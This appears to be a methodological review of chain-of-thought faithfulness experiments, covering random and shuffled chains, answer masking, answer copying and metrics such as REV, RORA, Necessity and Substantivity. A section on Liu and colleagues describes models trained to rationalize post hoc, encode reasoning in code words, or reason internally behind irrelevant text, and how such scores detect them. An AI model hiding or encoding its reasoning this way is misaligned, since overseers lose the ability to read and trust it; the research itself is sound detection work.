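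With random words in place of their reasoning chains, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek still scored 38.9% and 47.5%, well above chance. They could have picked the correct answers from the question alone, as the larger models of 2023 did on easier science questions. None of this accuracy should be credited to the random words unless they came from the chain itself, a possibility discussed below.

On AIME, the random-token and shuffled-token results disagree most clearly for GPT-OSS, which scored 4.0% with no chain, 12.5% with random tokens and 3.3% with shuffled tokens. The shuffled tokens came from the model's own solution, so they were far more relevant to the problem than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary and should not have led to a lower score.

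Chance is one possible reason for the gap of eight or nine points. The percentages are consistent with about ten chains for each of the 30 problems, and a model often gets the same problem right every time or wrong every time, so two or three problems could produce the gap. The uncertainty is therefore greater than it would be with 300 separate problems.

### What a random token can be

Another risk of drawing random tokens from a model's whole vocabulary is that the replacement may include special tokens, which mark where a turn or a block of reasoning starts and ends.

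Suppose a chain has 10,000 tokens drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, and one token in the vocabulary ends the reasoning. The chance of drawing that token at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 10%. If ten tokens in the vocabulary have a similar effect, the chance of drawing at least one of them is about 63%. An early end marker could make the rest of the random text look like part of the reply, and a marker for a new turn could make the model treat the text after it as a message from someone else.

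*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also replaces part of a chain with tokens from the vocabulary, and its code has an option to exclude special tokens and records the random seed. Chen and colleagues do not report whether they excluded special tokens. If they did not, a few special tokens among the random ones could explain some of the disagreement between the removal and random-token results, and the direction of the effect could depend on the model.

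By the same arithmetic, a particular AIME answer would appear in about 10% of such chains if the tokenizer gives each number up to 999 its own token. This doesn't undermine the baseline, because any given wrong answer is just as likely to appear.

### OLMo on code

After word shuffling, OLMo solved only 0.25% of the CodeElo problems, which is below all three floors. Token shuffling destroys more of the text, yet OLMo solved 12.8% after it. Loss of information therefore can't explain the lower score after word shuffling.

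Chen and colleagues also ran the version of OLMo that has had only pretraining, not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The table shows both versions' percent accuracy on CodeElo.

| Text before the answer | Pretrained only | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Intact chain | 53.2 | 55.9 |
| No chain | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Shuffled lines | 37.9 | 46.3 |
| Words shuffled within lines | 35.0 | 3.9 |
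| Lines shuffled, and words within them | 17.5 | 0.5 |
| Words shuffled across the chain | 9.9 | 0.25 |

The pretrained version and the assistant did about equally well with the intact chain and exactly equally well with no chain. When the words were shuffled only within their lines, the pretrained version still solved 35.0% of the problems, while the assistant solved 3.9%. The scrambled text therefore contained a good deal of usable information, but the assistant failed to turn it into working programs. It may have scrambled its code in the same way, or continued the scrambled text instead of writing a program. The score alone can't settle this, but reading a few dozen replies would.

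Chen and colleagues conclude from this comparison that assistant training neither helps nor hurts a model's ability to read disordered chains. That holds on AIME, where the two versions scored 78.3% and 77.7% after word shuffling, but on code, assistant training hurt this ability considerably. Their headline figure for shuffled words, 62% to 89% accuracy, applies only to AIME. On CodeElo, the three models scored between 0.25% and 31.1% with shuffled words, and even shuffling whole lines lowered OLMo's score by almost 10 points. Order matters more when the chain contains drafts of a program, because a program does not run with its lines out of order.

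### Random words that ought to contain the answer

On AIME, Chen and colleagues put most weight on the contrast between random words, which scored at most 2.7%, and shuffled words, which scored at least 62.2%. They conclude that replacing the words destroys all the signal while reordering them preserves most of it. Whether this follows depends on where the random words came from.

Chen and colleagues draw each word from the "original word-frequency distribution". At face value, this is the distribution of the chain under test. If the answer is k of the chain's N words, it survives with probability 1 − (1 − k/N)^N, as in the earlier sixteen-word example. For a long chain, this is close to

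1 − e^(−k),

which is 63% if it occurs once, 86% if it occurs twice and 95% if it occurs three times. The expected number of copies is k, the same as in the original.

Long chains tend to repeat their answers. In one printed example, the model must find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It finds the bases 21 and 49, then states their sum, 70, at least seven times as it rechecks its work. A random sample of words from this chain would omit 70 less than once in a thousand tries.

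Under this reading, the two controls are almost the same. Word shuffling draws all the words of a chain at random without replacement. Drawing the same number of words with replacement also puts them in random order, and changes only how often each word appears. Words that occurred once drop out 37% of the time, while frequent words stay frequent.

Random words and shuffled words should give fairly close scores. Even if every chain stated its answer only once, and the model failed whenever the answer dropped out, random words should keep about 63% of the accuracy of shuffled words. That would be roughly 39% for GPT-OSS and 57% for DeepSeek, but the reported scores for random words are nearly zero.

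The words lost when drawing with replacement could explain a lower score, but hardly one near zero. In another test, Chen and colleagues deleted every letter from the chains and shuffled what remained. This removes far more of the chain than drawing with replacement does, yet GPT-OSS still scored 37.3% on AIME.

The random words may instead have come from the pooled chains for a whole benchmark. AIME has 30 problems, so if the chains are about equally long, only one word in 30 would come from the chain for the problem at hand. An answer that appears seven times in its own chain would then appear among the random words about 0.23 times on average, and at least once in 21% of cases, unless chains for other problems contained the same number. The answers to the other 29 problems would be just as common, so one would expect a score near zero.

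Random words pooled from other problems' solutions work much better as a floor, since they contain little information about the particular problem. But they differ from a shuffled chain in several ways at once. The shuffled chain has the right topic, the right intermediate results and usually the right answer, while the pooled words have almost none of these. If the model did better with the shuffled chain, that would show that words from a problem's own solution help more than words from other solutions. It would not show which of those words matter, or whether the model needs their meanings or only the final number.

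A third possibility is to draw the random words from a frequency list for general English. Specific three-digit numbers and most mathematical notation would then hardly ever appear. The text would be independent of the problem, as a floor baseline should be, but it would also look nothing like a reasoning chain. Any difference between the results for this text and for shuffled words would therefore reflect both the loss of the solution and the change of style.

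The program could also have assembled the random text incorrectly. It might have dropped the spaces or line breaks, for example, or produced text so odd that the model stopped giving answers. The words could then have come from the chain after all, and the damage to the text would explain the near-zero score. OLMo's fall to chance on GPQA is consistent with this, because text that merely lacked useful information should have left it near the 35.9% it scored without a chain. But random words from elsewhere could also distract a model that much, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is right.

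The published wording supports the first reading, but the scores support the others. Anyone with the altered chains could test this by counting how many contain the correct answer. If the answer typically occurs three or more times in the original chains, finding it in about 95% or more of the altered ones would suggest that the words were drawn from the chain itself. A small percentage would suggest a wider source.

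### Shuffled words in a separate experiment

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) helps show how a chain's words affect the answer when they are in random order. Wang and Wei had one model write a chain, inserted it in a second model's context as if it were that model's own reply, and asked the second model for the final answer. In some of the eight pairings, the same model wrote the chain and gave the answer. The models came from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and the three main benchmarks were multiple choice.

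The table shows accuracy in one pairing across 1,500 examples. In the three-word version, the experimenters cut the chain into blocks of three words and shuffled the blocks.

| Text before the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9 |
| Shuffled words | 69.6 |
| Shuffled three-word blocks | 78.3 |
| Shuffled sentences | 83.5 |
| Intact chain | 84.2 |

The chain's words in random order provided 19.7 of the 34.3 points that the intact chain added. Keeping blocks of three neighboring words together raised the score from 69.6 to 78.3, which is 63% of the way to the 83.5 reached with shuffled sentences. Wang and Wei found the same pattern in all eight pairings. It also held on mathematical problems without answer options, though these sometimes required slightly longer blocks.

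They propose that a chain helps mostly through its words and their neighbors, and much less through the progress of the argument. This fits the AIME results if some of the "words" there were short expressions. It also makes the first interpretation of the random-word control less plausible. Under this proposal, words drawn from the chain with replacement should still help, though somewhat less than the chain's own words in shuffled order.

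Wang and Wei also randomly masked 30% or 50% of the concept words in the chain. This lowered accuracy, but by less than the chain had raised it, so a chain can still help after losing about a third of its rarer words. The comparison is imperfect because the remaining words kept their order.

One of their controls would be a useful addition to the random-word test. They replaced the chain with Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of about the same length, and accuracy was barely higher than with no chain. On-topic vocabulary is therefore not enough to raise accuracy much. If words from a chain still help after shuffling, they must carry something more specific, such as facts that single out an option or results the first model had already worked out.

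Models handle a shuffled reasoning chain better than a shuffled question. When Wang and Wei shuffled only the question, they had to keep much longer blocks intact to recover the same share of the loss. A question usually states each condition once, and its meaning can depend on which number belongs to which object. A finished chain already states those relations and often repeats the results, so its order matters less.

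## When the chain already states the answer

On AIME, GPT-OSS scored 91.3% with its chain of thought intact and 12.5% when random tokens replaced the chain. Random tokens remove the reasoning, but they also remove the final answer, which finished chains usually state and often repeat. A model that only copied the answer from its chain would show the same gap of almost 79 points. To tell copying from reasoning, an experimenter has to hide only the answer or damage the rest of the chain while keeping the answer.

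### Masking the answer, the letters and the digits

Chen and colleagues used black squares to mask every occurrence of the correct answer, every letter, or every digit in GPT-OSS's AIME chains. They repeated each test with the lines shuffled, with the question removed, and with both changes. The table gives percent accuracy in answer-only mode.

| Masked in the chain | Question shown | Question shown, lines shuffled | Question removed | Question removed, lines shuffled |
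|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Letters | 96.0 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 54.0 |
| Answer | 73.3 | 71.3 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| Letters and answer | 68.1 | 51.8 | 18.8 | 3.6 |
| Digits, including the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Masking only the answer lowered the score by 18 points, to 73.3%. That is still far above the 4.0% that GPT-OSS scored with no chain, so the rest of the chain helps and copying can't be the whole explanation. But the model may have needed very little of the rest. In the chain about number bases described earlier, masking removes only the 70 from "21+49 = 70", so the model can recover the answer by adding two numbers.

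The 18-point drop also doesn't measure how often the model copies, because it counts only the cases in which the model had no good alternative to copying. The model might copy the answer whenever it can see one and calculate only when it can't.

Masking the letters appeared to raise accuracy by 4.7 points, but that is only 14 of the 300 chains, and two problems could account for the difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the prose is redundant, which holds only while the question or the answer is visible. When both were hidden, masking the letters as well lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 18.8%. The words evidently indicate how to use the numbers when nothing else does.

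With the question removed and the letters masked, GPT-OSS scored 92.8% when the lines were in order and 54.0% when they were shuffled, even though the answer was visible both times. In the other rows where the answer was visible, shuffling lowered the score much less. Without words or a question, the model probably has little except position to use in identifying which number is the answer.

The fall from 91.3% to zero in the last row can't by itself show that the model used the intermediate numbers, because an AIME answer is a number and masking the digits erases it too. The fairer comparison is with the row in which only the answer is masked. The fall from 73.3% to zero shows that the other numbers matter once the answer is gone, but not that they matter while it is still there. Zero is also slightly below the score with no chain, so the black squares may themselves have done some harm,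 for instance by leading the model to answer with a square.

### What a mask leaves behind

A masked answer can still be easy to guess from the text around it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, measured this on 158 Chinese puzzles, each a slightly altered version of a familiar problem. They told five reasoning models the correct answer, collected the models' chains, and gave these back with the puzzles. Average accuracy was 77.0% with the answer visible and 57.9% with it masked. When they also deleted the sentences that gave the answer away, accuracy fell to 46.5%. Without any chain, it was about 28%.

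More than a third of the gain that survived masking therefore came from sentences that hinted at the answer. The remaining 18 points or so came from other parts of the chain, which is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the models mostly rely on the stated answer. The models could also reason before they replied, so these scores reflect both reading the chain and solving the puzzle again.

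Grammar can also reveal a masked word. In the made-up sentence "Yesterday the man ■ ride the horse", the verb form "ride" suggests that the square hides "did not". In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) report pilot experiments in which models exploited such clues.

Masking may also do harm just by damaging the text. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) controls for this by masking the same number of randomly chosen reasoning tokens. It measures how well the confidence of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, separates its right answers from its wrong ones on visual math problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the score was 0.52 without a chain and 0.12 with one. Masking the answer raised it to 0.20, while masking random tokens lowered it to −0.03. The improvement therefore came specifically from hiding the answer. Chen and colleagues have no such control for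 their 18-point drop.

Another option is to cut the chain before it first states the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates this point in AIME chains by searching for the correct integer as a standalone number. The cut may come very early. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two models mentioned the correct answer within the first fifth of their reasoning in about 36% of chains on MATH-500. Some of these mentions may be coincidences, since a small number can also appear as part of an unrelated calculation step.

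### Keeping the answer and changing the other numbers

The AIME table has no row that hides the intermediate numbers but keeps the answer visible. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, ran a version of this test on three small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Liu took GSM8K problems that each model had solved, replaced every number in the chain except the answer with a wrong one, and made the model answer immediately. Qwen was still right on every problem and Llama on 99% of them, about the same as with the intact chain. Gemma handled inserted chains poorly in general, scoring 58% with the altered chain and 60% with the intact one.

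For these models, the correct intermediate numbers added almost nothing to accuracy when the chain already stated the answer. Liu next tested whether the models could use those numbers when the answer was missing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Text before the answer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| All numbers wrong | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Correct steps, wrong final answer | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
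| Correct steps, cut before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| The same, plus a closing sentence without numbers | 46.1 | 19.7 | 21.3 |

Qwen scored 39.9% when the chain stopped before the answer but only 7.6% when a wrong answer followed the same steps. In 92% of the wrong-answer cases, it repeated the wrong number. Replacing the answer with a false one is therefore a poor way to remove it, because the model can copy the false one instead. An experimenter who ran only this test would conclude that Qwen can't use the correct steps at all. Its ability to use them is modest, though, because in about three quarters of the problems where the models recovered the answer, a single operation on the last visible result was enough.

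The wording around the last number affected whether the models repeated it. When Liu added a wrong number to the end of an otherwise correct chain, Qwen gave that number as its answer 89% of the time when it followed "the answer is", 45% when it stood alone, and 21% when it followed "Note:". Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were more selective.

Liu also notes that when the models wrote their own chains, their answers matched the last number in the chain about 97% of the time, and more than 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. This is weaker evidence, because a model that calculates a wrong result, writes it down and then reports it would produce the same match.

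### The place where the answer stands

Copying also distorts experiments that look for the most important steps in a chain. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) used the common design of putting errors into one third of the chain at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. The chains were GSM8K's reference solutions, which ended with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". The errors were swapped operators and numbers increased by one.

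Qwen2.5-3B scored 97% when its chain of thought had no errors. Errors in the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but errors in the last third cut it to 21%. This drop doesn't show that the last steps matter most, because the last third also contained the answer. Garcia removed only the sentence that stated the answer and repeated the test. Errors in the last third then lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, and errors in the middle third lowered it to 89.7%.

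The drop from 76 points to four shows that the original result depended on the answer sentence. It is weaker evidence of whether the model calculates. GSM8K solutions usually end their last calculation with the result, so the answer was probably still in the text. Some of the solutions also had only four steps, so without the answer sentence the last third may have contained little for errors to corrupt.

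In a separate test, Garcia paired correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong answer sentence. Qwen2.5-3B was right 95% of the time when corrupted reasoning was followed by the correct answer, but only 40% of the time when correct reasoning was followed by a wrong one. It scored 100% when both were correct and 2% when both were wrong.

Position matters as well as wording. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the chain, but 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a heading before the question.

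Garcia presents this as a problem for the experiments by Lanham and colleagues. It applies less directly to their test with added mistakes, because the model itself wrote the rest of the chain after the mistake, including any statement of the answer. The problem arises when the experimenter changes one step and keeps the original ending.

Larger models are also less likely to follow a wrong final answer. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, two models with 7 billion parameters were right in at most 2% of cases, while Phi-4, with 14 billion, was right in 39% and Qwen2.5-32B in 94%. Chen and colleagues found similar resistance in GPT-OSS. They inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the correct answer appeared, and accuracy stayed at 91.3%. They conclude that the model doesn't just choose the most frequent candidate. However, the correct answer was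 still in the chain and no calculation supported 123, so replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one would be a harder test.

To check whether Qwen2.5-3B needs to write its chain, Garcia stopped it after each step of its own solutions and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions. The model reached the answer by writing the steps, and only then copied it.

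### Hiding all the numbers

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, prevented copying by replacing the numbers in a chain with a placeholder. They wanted to know whether longer reasoning helps because of its content or because it gives the model more tokens to compute with.

They had models solve problems from eight benchmarks, then had a model write a short and a long version of each solution, using the same operations. In one problem, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8, gives away 5 and doubles what is left. The short version is three equations, while the long one describes the boy getting toys, giving some away and doubling the rest. Four models then read the question and one version of the solution with its numbers hidden, and completed "The answer is".

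The long version did better in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark under at least one of two checks that the versions were equivalent. When a language model did the checking, the gain was typically one to four points, and many of the individual gains could be due to chance.

Wang and Reid then ran what they call a more aggressive version on 200 problems from each of four math benchmarks. The advantage of the long text grew by a median factor of 3.24. For Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, it rose from 0.5 to 22.6 points. If longer chains helped only because they contain more numbers to copy, hiding the numbers should have shrunk the advantage.

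The size of this increase is hard to interpret. With its numbers hidden, the short text of the toy problem is a row of placeholders joined by plus, minus and times signs, while the long text still describes what happens to the toys. The gap can therefore widen because the short text has become useless, even if the long text is no more useful than before. Wang and Reid accept that the short texts become nearly uninformative and treat the result as a stress test. It is also unclear what made this version more aggressive, since they describe both versions as replacing every number.

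They tested filler in a separate experiment, with the numbers visible. They rewrote GSM8K's reference solutions at several lengths and cut each one before its final calculation, so there was no answer to copy. For the filler condition, they padded the short version from an average of 19 words to about 119 with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The real solutions closest in length averaged 139 words. The table gives differences in accuracy in percentage points.

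| Model | Padded short solution minus short solution | Longer solution minus padded short solution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Wang and Reid's summary that filler recovered none of the benefit is correct for five of the models. In Mistral-7B, filler recovered about a sixth of the benefit, a statistically significant gain. The filler runs also did not hide the numbers, so they can't show what filler would do for a chain without those numbers.

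This design isolates the effect of the extra words better than replacing a whole chain with dots does, because the padded text keeps the short solution and the model still has the essential steps. Wang and Reid found the same thing without rewriting any chains. They paired shorter and longer chains that a model had written for the same problem with the same plan. For 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500, the longer chains were 0.5 points less accurate on average.

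### An answer with no reasoning

Research on explanations offers a control that keeps the answer and leaves out the reasoning. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) call it a vacuous rationale, a sentence that merely combines the question with its answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Their metric, also called REV, measures how much an explanation adds to such a sentence.

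It rests on a variant of the conditional mutual information introduced earlier. For a math problem, the question already determines the correct answer, so an ideal reader with unlimited time would learn nothing from any chain. Conditional V-information replaces the ideal reader with a limited class of readers, V, such as all the models one can get by training a particular neural network. It is the reduction in the best such reader's average uncertainty about the answer when the explanation is added. For a single example with answer y, explanation r and vacuous sentence b, the score is

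REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b).

The model g is trained to predict the answer from the explanation and the vacuous sentence together, and g′ is trained on the vacuous sentence alone. A positive score means the explanation adds support for the answer, and zero means it adds none.

Suppose a reader gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.30 after random tokens, 0.90 after the vacuous sentence, and 0.95 after the vacuous sentence plus an explanation that cold slows decay (these numbers are invented). Measured against random tokens, the vacuous sentence scores log(0.90/0.30) = 1.10 and the version with the explanation scores log(0.95/0.30) = 1.15, so a text with no reasoning scores almost as high as one with reasoning. Measured against the vacuous sentence, the vacuous sentence itself scores zero and the version with the explanation scores log(0.95/0.90) = 0.05. The vacuous sentence is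 the stricter control because it already contains the answer, so a text gets no credit for merely stating it.

The example also shows a drawback of this method. If the vacuous sentence makes the answer nearly certain, a good explanation can add little. Jiang and colleagues found this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Human explanations had a REV score of −0.04, while the statement "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" scored 0.15.

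The score in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, described earlier, gives equal weight to two groups of explanations, those that reveal the answer and those that don't, regardless of each group's size. Its simulator, a trained model that stands in for a human reader, could recover the answer from the explanation alone for about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another. The other 3% therefore determine half the score. If every explanation reveals the answer, the score is undefined.

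Jiang and colleagues propose an alternative, RORA, which finds the words that reveal the answer, rewrites them to fit each possible answer, and trains a reader model to ignore them. The next table compares the three measures on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions with human explanations. The scales differ, so only the order within each column matters.

| Text | REV | Leakage-adjusted | RORA |
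|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 0.284 | 0.365 | 1.30 |
| Human explanation plus the answer | 0.271 | 0.373 | 1.33 |
| Vacuous sentence | 0.013 | 0.425 | 0.325 |
| Answer only | −0.010 | 0.506 | 0.025 |

The leakage-adjusted score ranks the bare answer highest and the human explanation lowest, although it was meant to correct for such leaks. REV and RORA both put the real explanations well ahead.

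All three measures describe how useful a text is to a separately trained reader, so they measure the information in the text, not whether the answering model depends on it. An experimenter can test dependence by giving the answering model the vacuous sentence in place of its chain. The score shows how much accuracy the model can get by copying alone. Garcia's chains with corrupted reasoning and a correct answer come close to this control. Qwen2.5-3B scored 95% with them and 100% with intact chains, so sound reasoning contributed at most five percentage points when the model read a finished chain. The intact chains would seem to contribute 94 points if they were compared with the 6% the model scored from the question alone.

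## Substituting fluent reasoning about another problem

An irrelevant-reasoning control looks like reasoning but contains nothing about the problem, whereas the vacuous sentence gives the answer without the reasoning.

Replacing reasoning with dots or random tokens also removes ordinary sentences and the familiar layout of steps, and a short run of dots removes most of the length. Any of these losses might change an answer. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, found that disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change their decisions. Counting changed decisions therefore greatly overstated how much the models depended on the content of the reasoning. Measured against neutral filler, that dependence was modest but statistically reliable.

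Substituting reasoning about another problem preserves fluency, length and format, but it also introduces that problem's numbers, intermediate results and conclusion. If accuracy falls, the cause may be either the loss of the model's own reasoning or the misleading content of the substitute.

### Necessity and Substantivity

Liu and colleagues use both removal and irrelevant reasoning of equal length, scored as Necessity and Substantivity. As a reminder, both scores compare the answer's probability after the model's own chain, p_orig, with its probability under the control, p_control:

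(log p_orig − log p_control) / −(log p_orig + log p_control).

A third score, Paraphrasability, uses a reworded chain and has the opposite sign, so it is negative if rewording makes the answer less likely.

The formula is easier to follow in terms of −log p, often called surprisal, which is zero when the answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. If the control multiplies the surprisal by k, the score is (k − 1)/(k + 1). The score depends only on k, not on how far the probability fell.

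| p_orig | p_control | Surprisal grows by a factor of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 15.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 10.0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the model goes from being nearly certain of its answer to probably giving a different one. In the second, it would still give the same answer 99 times in 100, yet the score is almost as high, and higher than in the third row, where the answer becomes ten times less likely. Cases like the second row are common because models are often almost certain of their answer after a finished chain, which usually states it. Anyone who reports the score should also report the two probabilities.

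### Training models to have known defects

To test whether the scores work, Liu and colleagues needed models whose defects they knew in advance. They first chose three tasks where a chain of thought clearly helps. Qwen3-4B scored between 15% and 18% on them without a chain, and between 92.5% and 100% with one.

In binary alternation, the model has to find the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of zeros and ones alternate, or answer −1 if no swaps can. One string in the data, 10001111001110, has eight ones and six zeros, so it cannot alternate and the answer is −1. Calendar arithmetic includes problems such as counting the business days between two dates. In largest island, the model has to find the size of the largest connected patch of ones in a grid of zeros and ones.

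They then trained four versions of a different model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, with 5,000 examples per task.

| Version | What it learned to write | Expected Necessity | Expected Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Correct reasoning | Positive | Positive |
| Post-hoc | Correct reasoning, after a prompt that gives the answer | Near zero | No prediction |
| Encoded | Correct reasoning in code words | Positive | Positive |
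| Internalized | Reasoning about one of the other two tasks | Positive | Near zero |

The encoded version wrote "sun" for 1 and "sol-day" for Monday in calendar problems. The internalized version wrote about calendars when solving a binary string problem, islands when solving a calendar problem, and binary strings when solving an island problem. It was supposed to work out the answer internally while writing this text. Deleting the text should then hurt performance, because the model would lose positions at which to compute, but swapping it for other irrelevant text should not.

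### How well the scores separated them

Liu and colleagues compared each defective version with the healthy one using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their pooled standard deviation. As training went on, d rose for the pairs of metric and version they had predicted. Necessity scores increasingly differed between the post-hoc and healthy versions, as did Substantivity scores between the internalized and healthy versions.

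The encoded version fitted the expected results less well. Its Substantivity should have matched the healthy version's, but by the last checkpoint it was lower on calendar arithmetic and higher on largest island. Paraphrasability distinguished the encoded version, but the signal tended to fade later in training. With three ways of rewording the chains, the encoded version's average score was between −0.02 and −0.05, or half to four fifths of a standard deviation below zero. An effect of that size can show up in an average over many chains, but it is weak evidence about any single chain.

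The Necessity scores were also surprisingly low. Averages for all versions were about 0.05 to 0.35 on binary alternation and within roughly 0.15 of zero on calendar arithmetic, even for the healthy version. A drop in the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.80 would give a score of 0.35. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with tasks chosen because a model mostly fails them without a chain.

One possible reason is that the accuracies came from Qwen and the scores from OLMo. Another is that the scored text may include a phrase the model could have worded differently. Uncertainty about the wording would add the same surprisal to both terms and pull the score toward zero. If the exact wording had a probability of 0.1 in either condition, the fall from 0.9 to 0.2 would score 0.24 instead of 0.88.

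### A model that fails looks like one that hides its reasoning

The next table gives each version's accuracy at the end of training, in percent.

| Version | Binary alternation | Calendar arithmetic | Largest island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 97 | 91 | 99 |
| Post-hoc | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Encoded | 94 | 87 | 61 |
| Internalized | 98 | 11 | 48 |

On calendar arithmetic, the internalized version did worse than Qwen without a chain. It had learned to write irrelevant text without learning to solve the problems internally. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train this version and the encoded one without losing accuracy, and they say this may explain some of the unexpected scores.

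Substantivity can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that reasons in secret, because p_orig is the probability of the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. A model that guesses from the question will make much the same guess after any irrelevant text, so its score will be near zero. An overseer who wants to know which has happened would have to look at accuracy.

Binary alternation is the better candidate for hidden reasoning. Once the model has checked that the zeros and ones are balanced, the answer depends only on how many digits are out of place, and a transformer can count those in parallel. But one simpler explanation for the 98% is that training on 5,000 examples taught the model to answer directly, in which case the irrelevant text added nothing. Training a version on answers alone would have tested this, as it did in the maze experiments with Qwen3-8B.

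The model may also have kept reasoning about the real problem. Before any training, OLMo scored 90% to 92% on all three tasks when the prompt told it to reason about an unrelated problem. It presumably didn't follow the instruction, since nothing suggests that it could solve calendar problems that well without reasoning about them. By the middle of training, its calendar score had dropped to 16%, as expected if it had started following the instruction.

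### What else changed in the prompt

Both controls change the prompt as well as the chain. For Necessity, Liu and colleagues add an instruction not to produce any reasoning. For Substantivity, they instruct the model to reason about an unrelated task, so that the substituted text looks like what the prompt requested. Each score therefore combines the effect of the instruction with the effect of the missing or altered chain.

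The instruction not to reason can raise Necessity even when the model knows the answer. *Thinking Inertia* found that models often reason even when told not to. They can't do so here, because the experimenter only measures the probability of a fixed answer. But a model inclined to start with "First, count the ones" still gives that opening much of its probability, which leaves less for the answer. Starting the reply with "Answer:" in both conditions would remove most of this effect.

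The post-hoc version has a more basic problem. Its prompt for the Necessity test still includes "The correct answer is", followed by the answer, so the model can copy the answer without needing a chain. This version is still useful as a minimum check, because a score that couldn't detect such an obvious case would be worthless. But safety researchers worry about a different kind of rationalization, in which the model reaches a conclusion that the prompt doesn't give it and then writes a justification.

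In the post-hoc version, the prompt for the Substantivity test leaves out the sentence with the answer. The model loses both the chain and the answer, so a high score wouldn't show that it had been using the chain.

The internalized version has the opposite advantage. It was trained to write irrelevant reasoning under an instruction to do so, and its Substantivity test uses the same instruction and substitutes other irrelevant reasoning. For a binary string, for example, one text about calendars replaces another. The probability of the answer should therefore hardly change. For the encoded and post-hoc versions, both the instruction and the kind of text are new.

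The setup therefore nearly guarantees the internalized version's low score. A harder test would use a model that reasons internally while writing plausible but empty text about the right problem, because a developer is more likely to overlook that behavior. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the chain, an experimenter could also give the healthy version its own chain together with the instruction to write about something else. If the probability still fell, the instruction would be responsible for that part of the score.

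Liu and colleagues mention a related limitation. Intensive training on one reasoning format can make any altered chain unfamiliar to a model, which raises the model's scores for reasons unrelated to the health of its reasoning.

### Swapping chains between exam questions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped chains between questions without first training the models on swapped chains. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the four-option exam questions of MMLU. They compared ordinary chains with those of COCONUT, a method in which the model feeds its own internal vectors back into itself instead of writing text, and swapped these vectors between questions too.

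| Model | Own chain | Swapped chain | Answers that changed | Own vectors | Swapped vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 | 25.3 | 73.1 | 39.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 37.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 23.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 71.0 |

All figures are percentages, and the changed-answers column refers to the written chains. Llama 2's 75.2% may be a misprint, since it is oddly high for an older model and identical to Qwen's score.

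Zhang and colleagues conclude that models treat a written chain as real reasoning and let it shape the answer, while the vectors have little influence. The swapped chains clearly did influence the answers, but there is no score with the chain removed to show whether the models had needed their own chains.

The swapped vectors give a rough substitute for that score, because a vector from another question carries no information about the present one. Falcon still answered 71.0% of the questions correctly with swapped vectors, so it could evidently answer most of MMLU from the question alone, but it answered only 23.7% correctly with swapped chains. The other three models also scored between 15 and 33 points lower with swapped chains than with swapped vectors. The comparison is imperfect because the models were trained differently for the two methods, but it suggests that much of the drop occurred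 because the swapped chain misled the models, not because they lacked a useful one.

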